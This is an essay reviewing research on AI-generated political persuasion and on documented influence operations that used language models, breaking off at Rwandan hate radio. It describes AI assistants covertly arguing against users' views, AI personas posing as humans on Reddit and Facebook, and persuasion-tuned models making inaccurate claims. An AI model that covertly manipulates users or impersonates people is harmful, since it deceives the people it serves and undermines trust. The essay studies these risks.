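The first experiments mostly used single messages. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write its own versions. About 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found that AI-written messages also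 shifted views on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the effect of conversations with AI in the conspiracy-theory experiment that Simon and Altay cited. Talking to GPT-4 reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a starting point.

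### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns, or nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

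Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

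To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-weight models they tested by 2.3 points. The smallest, a version of Llama, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. This makes Yoshua Bengio's scenario of Russia adapting Llama for propaganda more plausible.

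Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling GPT-4.1 to concentrate on facts and evidence made it less persuasive.

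About 81% of the models' claims in the British study were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and would move those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

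The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a model that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### Voters in three countries

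Opinions about a particular policy may be easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people chatted with a model that supported a candidate in a national election. Waldron (2026) gives the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier campaigns.

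The effects were much bigger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points before the 2025 elections. Rand told AFP, in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten people in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

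*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. It also describes a test in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double figures. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, but many had never thought much about psychedelics. If so, AI might influence how people interpret a sudden and confusing event more than it influences old party loyalties.

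In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

### Whether personal information helps

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the debate experiment that critics of Narayanan and Kapoor cited. In it, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received basic facts about them, such as their age and political party. When GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without it, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage.

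These results don't establish that the personal information made the difference, because a reliable result and an unreliable one may not differ reliably from each other. Larger studies suggest that targeting adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the listener and found an average gain of 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

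These experiments used demographic details and a few stated opinions, so they provide little evidence about how well an AI persona could persuade somebody it had talked to for a year. They do suggest that a propagandist could skip collecting data on voters and lose very little persuasive effect.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Older studies comparing how persuasive AI and people are had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that differences in context largely explained the wide variation in their results.

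Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat people in the quiz experiment that Jack Clark cited. Those people could earn a bonus for succeeding, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

Most people have little practice at persuading strangers, even for money, so skilled persuaders are a much harder test for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with both groups. The models changed the other person's opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 7.2 for the top performers in a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on topics they had chosen themselves. None of the 275 people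 tested in the first two studies reliably beat the models.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be chance. The AI did no better than the debaters when the researchers restricted it to messages about as short and slow as theirs. Without the restriction, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

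The models' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information they can produce, rather than from the insight into human weakness that Hinton fears. It might disappear on platforms where people write short comments and ignore long ones. But a swarm could still influence many people without being more persuasive than a champion debater, if it could hold a hundred thousand conversations as well as it holds one.

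The study also poses a problem for Hugo Mercier's theory that people check what they are told. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. People may judge claims about their own street better than claims about tax policy, but the experiment gives little reason to trust them to spot a false statistic.

Newer models also persuade people more than campaign advertising does. Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a person making the case. Earlier work with older Claude models had found no such gap. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the video lasted at most a minute and the conversations took longer.

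### From opinions to actions

Giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also change what people do. Models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to another website and entering a name and email address. Talking to a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

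The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

The experiment suggests that AI can help turn agreement into action, which a study measuring only opinions would largely miss. This is probably more relevant to mass violence than the results about opinions, because someone trying to start a massacre could concentrate on people who already hate their neighbours. Still, signing a petition takes only a few minutes and carries no risk.

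Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21 pence.

The result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving money away is, in a narrow sense, against the giver's interests. But many people are glad to have given 21 pence to a children's charity, and they would not feel the same about handing over their savings.

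### The secret trial on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that posed as ordinary members. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 17% of replies based only on the post earned a delta. The figure was 18% when the model also had guesses about the poster's age, politics and other characteristics, and 9% when the researchers had trained a model on past replies that had earned deltas. About 3% of human replies earned one.

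The AI replies may well have been better than most human ones, but it is hard to believe on this evidence that they were three to six times better. The researchers did not choose at random which posts would get a human reply. Their human figure covers everyone who commented, including people who wrote one hasty sentence, while the AI system drafted 16 replies to each post and picked the best. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted.

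Perhaps more important for the debate about swarms, the draft also reports that in four months no member raised a concern that AI might have written the replies.

The forum's moderators made the trial public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and that nobody had consented to take part. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. The draft remains available but has not gone through a journal's checks.

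### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A later, better-designed trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested the effect of an AI assistant that covertly argues against its users' views. The researchers built a working assistant and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it, all of whom knew they were in a study. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had a neutral assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

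The open conversation increased support for the chatbot's side by 21 points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion increased it by about 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The assistant had few chances to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. Its mentions were usually brief. Users whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

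Part of the tenfold gap may come from timing, because the open conversation's effect was measured immediately, while many covert mentions were weeks old. Even among users who had given the assistant an opportunity for a covert mention in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

Although the covert assistant's approach was restrained, its users were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) suggests that suspecting an AI of bias also makes it less persuasive.

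The trial supports Simon and Altay's doubts about chatbots that slip politics into everyday help. It is less reassuring about personas on political forums, where people come to argue and expect long replies about topics like tax policy. Velez and colleagues also point out that they changed only the assistant's instructions, and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

### From one conversation to a whole population

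The figures from these experiments apply to people who had the conversation. To estimate the effect on a whole country, we also need to know how many people would have it and how much of the effect would last:

*change in the population = share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that remains*

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured a chatbot's reach in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

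In the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points among the people they reached again. Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points remained, or about 15% of the original effect.

If all 10 million adults in a country saw the advertisement, about 88,000 would have the conversation. The 12.9-point effect in the experiment would then move average opinion across the country by about 0.11 points on the 100-point scale (0.0088 × 12.9), which is too small for any opinion poll to detect. Several months later, about 0.02 points would be left.

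The result depends heavily on how many people have the conversation. If a fifth of adults had it, average opinion would move by 2.6 points at first and 0.4 points in the long run. If they had it the day before a vote, the later fading would not affect the outcome. The calculation does not include the effects of people repeating the arguments to friends or of opponents answering them.

Suppose 30% of adults already use a company's AI assistant, and covert persuasion increases their support for a policy by 1 point, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues. National support would rise by 0.3 points. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assume that a chatbot conversation produces a lasting increase of 5 points. Under that assumption, the advertisements would raise national support by only about 0.04 points. Covert persuasion could therefore change national support more, even with a much smaller effect on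 each person, although the true effect in the trial by Velez and colleagues may have been zero.

### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen, Kalla and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, depending on how they recruited people. Dividing by the 5-point effect gives $48 to $74 for each additional supporter, compared with their estimate of $100 for ordinary video advertising.

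That makes AI look cheaper, but the comparison rests on a very cautious assumption about advertising. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. If 14% carried over for both, advertising would cost about $7 per supporter and chatbots between $340 and $530. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but far from the roughly fifty times more persuasive they would need to be to match advertising's cost.

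Advertising is also easier to expand. The cheapest way to recruit people for chatbot conversations was a survey website with about 110,000 active American users, which would yield roughly 5,500 supporters before running out of users. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods.

Cost per supporter matters to a political party that needs millions of votes, but it would hardly matter to someone who was trying to influence twenty militia leaders and could spend thousands of dollars on each.

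### Calling true reports fake

AI might also affect opinion by giving people a reason to reject the truth. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal and then saw a made-up response from that politician. Politicians kept more support when they dismissed the story as fake than when they apologised or stayed silent.

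The trick worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. It also did not reduce people's general trust in the media, which is somewhat reassuring given the gradual loss of trust that Schroeder and colleagues describe. However, these experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. Viewers who have since seen dozens of deepfakes may be more willing to believe a politician who says a genuine recording is fake. A government could use the same excuse to dismiss footage of a massacre.

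### Attention, opposition and violence

Most of these experiments paid people for their attention, and the drop from 21 points to 1 in the trial by Velez and colleagues suggests how much that can matter. Participants also usually heard only one side, whereas a real voter who spends ten minutes with a chatbot then hears opposing views from family, on television and on their phone.

Relying on stated opinions is another weakness, because some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue, however, that this would not explain effects that last for months. The petitions and donations are better evidence, but they were small, legal acts that most people consider respectable.

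No experiment has tested whether AI can incite people to violence, and we can't infer this from the petition results. People who join an attack on a neighbouring village risk prison or death, and they usually join alongside people they know. Participants in the experiments sat alone at a screen, with no crowd outside and no local leader telling them that the police would not intervene.

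## What influence operations have achieved in practice

Researchers paid for the audience in these chatbot experiments, but a real influence operation has to find its own. Most documented operations, with or without AI, barely reached anyone outside their own network of accounts, though a few reached newspapers and parliaments. It is much harder to establish whether any of them changed many people's minds.

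### Output, reach and effect

Suppose an agency has 5,000 fake accounts, each of which posts 20 messages a day for a month. The total of three million messages measures only the operators' effort. The campaign's reach is the number of real people who saw any of it, which could be close to zero if the accounts have no followers but each other. Its effect is the difference it made to what people thought or did, which could be zero even if millions saw it. A single email that fools the right official could have a large effect with almost no reach.

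Published figures often do not distinguish between these. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) discusses the best-known figure, that 126 million Americans on Facebook could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency between January 2015 and August 2017. The agency was a Russian company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as Americans. The figure includes people who may have scrolled past a single post, and it leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. The agency also wrote more than nine million tweets, but more of them were in Russian than in English.

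Even a visible result can be hard to interpret. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic centre and invited one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the operation a success, but later pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the agency was trying to draw a crowd or start a gunfight.

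Nimmo, who now investigates misuse at OpenAI, proposed judging an operation by how far its message travels from where the operators planted it. Investigators can observe this while the operation is running, without knowing its aim.

| Category | How far the message has travelled | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
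| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads among real users on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly ran |
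| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters's false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The Russian theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior party officials resigned |

The scale ranks possible impact, which may differ from actual impact. For example, a politician can repeat a story in a debate and convince nobody. Category Six also covers much more than large-scale harm. It includes the Houston rallies because of the invitation to bring guns. Most operations that reach Category Six publish documents stolen by hacking, so they are weak evidence of what communication alone can do.

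*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale works better for operations that need to go viral than for those that don't. An AI persona that spent months befriending one civil servant would stay in Category One until the civil servant acted.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

Researchers have measured the Internet Research Agency's work before the 2016 American election more carefully than any other operation. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, and asked them afterwards how they had voted (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to identify the agency's posts.

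They estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Donald Trump anyway, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

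Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's policy views or votes. They estimated a swing in voting of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. To win, Hillary Clinton would have had to reverse her defeats in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the largest of which was by 0.77 points.

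A switch from Clinton to Trump by 0.78% of Twitter users could have decided Michigan but not the election, assuming that Twitter users were spread evenly across the country and voted at the same rate as everyone else. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so those switching would have made up about 0.16% of all adults. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between the two would have moved by about 0.33 points.

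The study has weaknesses. One per cent of 1,496 people is only about 15, so a few heavily exposed people had a large influence on the results. The agency's posts did not reach people at random, and the researchers knew what was in each feed but not what its owner read. They had no Facebook data and could not study the effect of the hacked emails. They also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

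In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, in October 2017 and again in November. People who first interacted with the agency's accounts between the surveys did not change noticeably on any of six measures, such as how warmly they felt towards the other party. The people most likely to interact with the accounts already followed mostly politicians from their own side and took a strong interest in politics, so they had little room to become more partisan.

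However, only 44 people in the main analysis had interacted with the accounts. A simple comparison between them and the 1,106 who had not would have a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106)). The nine-point shift in the earlier example of a chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage was 0.36 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect somewhat smaller than that. A second analysis covered 213 people who had interacted with the accounts over about two years and also found no effect, but it relied on a single question about ideology. Bail and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the agency influenced the 2016 election.

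*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) points the other way. It found that the agency's tweets fell by about 35% on Russian public holidays, when its staff seem to have taken time off. On the same days, the implied chance of a Republican victory in 2016 on the betting site PredictIt fell by about one percentage point. Americans have no obvious reason to bet according to the Russian calendar, so the holidays work rather like an experiment in which trolling is reduced for a day.

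This method can detect effects on people who never saw a Russian tweet, which the surveys cannot. But bets reflect who people expect to win, not how they will vote, and the result depends on only 15 holidays. The researchers found no effect on early odds for the 2020 election or on the general mood of English-language tweets. The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because cutting four posts a day by 35% would remove only one or two from a feed that also held about 140 from politicians and news organisations, and gamblers would have had to react within hours.

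### A fake news site before and after AI

In 2016 Russia's propagandists had to write or copy everything themselves, but by late 2023 some of them had handed much of that work to a language model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda: Evidence of AI's Impact from a State-Backed Disinformation Campaign*, studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia posing as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. From 20 September they used a model to rewrite the articles first, and they sometimes forgot to delete the notes it added. One article still included a note that its tone was cynical towards the American government and NATO.

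After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the previous few months. It also covered a wider range of subjects, because the model could translate Russian state media and add a political slant to ordinary news reports. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which to run.

To check whether quality had suffered, the researchers tested articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets persuaded readers, with no reliable difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible with either set.

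AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish much more without becoming less convincing, although something else at the site may have changed at the same time. The study did not measure how many people read the additional articles. One of the site's most successful stories falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, which would put it in Category Five. Most of its audience came through politicians. But Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted fictions, and think the rest of the site's content, which AI helped to produce, served mainly as a backdrop that made the site look genuine.

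### Software that runs the personas

Other operators have tried to automate the accounts as well as the writing. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system was meant to profile people, write messages to suit them and post from realistic fake accounts. According to the documents, the company had carried out campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy said it did not specially collect data on American officials. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to do, but companies tend to exaggerate what their products can achieve. There is no public evidence that its messages changed opinions in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

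In April 2025, Anthropic reported that an operator for hire had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each should like, share or reply to other users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator wanted long, steady contact rather than sudden attention, so the lack of viral posts is weak evidence about whether the service worked.

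*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) ranks such systems by how much they do without people. The simplest only help someone write or translate. More advanced systems give many personas separate identities but leave people in charge. The next step would be agents that change their own messages and targets according to what works, and eventually agents that revise their own goals. The service that Anthropic caught had many personas and made some of its own decisions, but people still ran the campaigns. The paper found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale.

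### Campaigns that OpenAI caught in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two operations that did badly on social media but better with editors. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its operators, some of them in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, used ChatGPT to write articles and then comments about them. One set of instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post.

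The other operation was probably Russian and produced long articles about African politics, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. But news sites in Africa published its articles, and regional news sites in Argentina published some from the operation defending Rudnev, so OpenAI rated both at the low end of Category Four. If Simon and Altay are right that a source's reputation is important, being published on those sites probably mattered more than the fluent writing.

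Two campaigns from China had less effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one network of accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were driving up electricity bills, and another that attacked American tariffs. Both used ChatGPT to produce comments and images. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One. The people behind the data-centre posts apparently worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They planned to create lifelike personas that would last for years, but nothing in their results suggests that they succeeded.

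A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August had put more effort into looking respectable. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong authors' names. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site, without linguistic clues that the operators were Russian. Few people saw these posts, but related channels on the messaging app Telegram had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the low end of Category Three.

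OpenAI could see only part of what is by far the largest effort in these reports. A person with ties to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the effort involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the operators ran themselves. The same person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such a refusal is only a minor obstacle to an organisation that has its own models.

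All of these are cases that a company caught. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, but not what they write with a model on their own computers. It judges a campaign's reach largely from public signs such as follower counts. Operators who leave their work reports in ChatGPT are also probably less careful than those who never appear in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI has interests of its own too, since the network behind the tariff campaign also seems to have spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. A company that publishes many cases and reports that they had little impact also makes itself look vigilant and its products look safe.

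### Elections since 2024

The elections of 2024 were the first big test of cheap AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan's study of 78 deepfakes from that year, collected by Wired magazine, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists protected themselves from the government by having AI newsreaders present their reports. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Both figures leave out any fakes that nobody recognised, and AI video has become far more convincing since.

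The most dramatic case was in Romania, though it is unclear how much AI contributed. Most polls had put Călin Georgescu, a nationalist presidential candidate, below 10%, but he came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence agencies then reported that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in support of him two weeks before the vote, and that someone had paid influencers to promote him. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing among other reasons the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI.

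The Romanian case would be Category Six on Nimmo's scale, because the state acted. But nobody has established how many of Georgescu's roughly two million voters chose him because of the fake accounts, and many Romanians were angry with the established parties for unrelated reasons. Romanian journalists later reported that one of those parties had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him.

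Romania shows that an operation can do serious damage without persuading a majority, if it gives officials enough reason to doubt a result. The damage then comes partly from the officials' response. The country voted again in May 2025 and elected a pro-European centrist, and its institutions kept working throughout, so the harm was limited rather than large-scale.

OpenAI published its report on the two Chinese campaigns five months before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Many Americans were already worried about energy prices and the local effects of data centres, so the operators could join an existing debate, but OpenAI found no sign that they had influenced it.

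### Mali and Ethiopia

Most of this evidence is about countries with many independent news outlets, in languages that AI companies and platforms handle well. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider how AI might change influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and distrust of institutions make the risks greater. They base their forecast on earlier research and do not measure any campaign's effects.

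Limited internet access reduces the number of people a fake account can reach directly, but it can also make false stories harder to correct. Only 36% of people in Africa were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. The people who are online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whom others listen to. If a local radio presenter repeats a story from a fake account, listeners have no profile to inspect, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

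In Mali, the usual checks on such a story are weak. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media workers said they worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security. Many people therefore learn about fighting from social media posts that nobody has verified. The Malian state, its armed opponents and foreign governments already compete to supply these posts, and AI could help any of them pose as ordinary witnesses.

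In Ethiopia, the state itself is one of the main propagandists. The government has organised what researchers call a "media army", along with paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad help spread its messages. AI-made images, videos and songs now promote Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea, and former officials have shared some of them. The government has also adopted the language of fact-checking for its own purposes. Simon and Altay expect officials to use AI to inform the public, but this is hard to apply to a country where the same officials run the propaganda campaign.

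AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a fake persona may make mistakes that give it away. But software that detects hate speech or coordinated accounts also performs worse in these languages. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn against treating a little-used language as protection, because propagandists can hire local speakers or switch to a more widespread language. The attackers probably have the advantage, because they need only a few good writers to correct a model's mistakes, while a platform has to check everything posted.

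### Whether successful campaigns go unseen

Most influence operations may fail, as the sceptics think, or investigators may mainly catch the badly run ones. The record so far partly fits both explanations.

Operators can stay hidden for a long time. DC Weekly ran in its final form for two and a half years before the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it, and the Burke Institute's website was 18 months old when OpenAI published its report. The secret trial on Reddit also escaped the forum members' notice. Even the best study of 2016 depends on detection, because Eady and colleagues used Twitter's list of Russian accounts and would have counted any that Twitter had missed as ordinary users.

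But hiding the author of a message is much easier than hiding the message. A campaign to change a whole country's opinions has to reach millions of people, and some of them will be journalists. Nimmo thinks few operations stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts reporters. The yacht story followed this pattern. Its Russian origin was secret for a while, but the story was public, so people could check it.

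Making persuasion subtle enough to escape notice seems to weaken it. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion had far less effect than open argument. A company with a very popular assistant might reach enough people to partly make up for the weaker effect, but a network of fake accounts probably would not.

This makes it unlikely that many large campaigns have secretly changed public opinion, but it is much weaker evidence against secret campaigns aimed at a few people. A private conversation with a legislator or a militia leader produces no followers, shares or news reports for an investigator to count. If the operator used a model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of the conversation either. The only sign might be the target's behaviour, which would probably look like an ordinary change of mind. GoLaxy's files on named politicians suggest that at least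 one company has considered targeting individuals.

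## Whether online content can start mass violence or a crisis between states

A massacre leaves evidence that can be studied, whereas a private conversation that changes an official's mind may leave none. Researchers can try to estimate how much of the killing would have happened without the messages that preceded it. The best evidence comes from cases in which chance largely determined which places received those messages.

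### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu hardliners had set up a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them and described this as self-defence. RTLM was the most popular station in the country and in effect became the government's mouthpiece when the extremists seized power in April.

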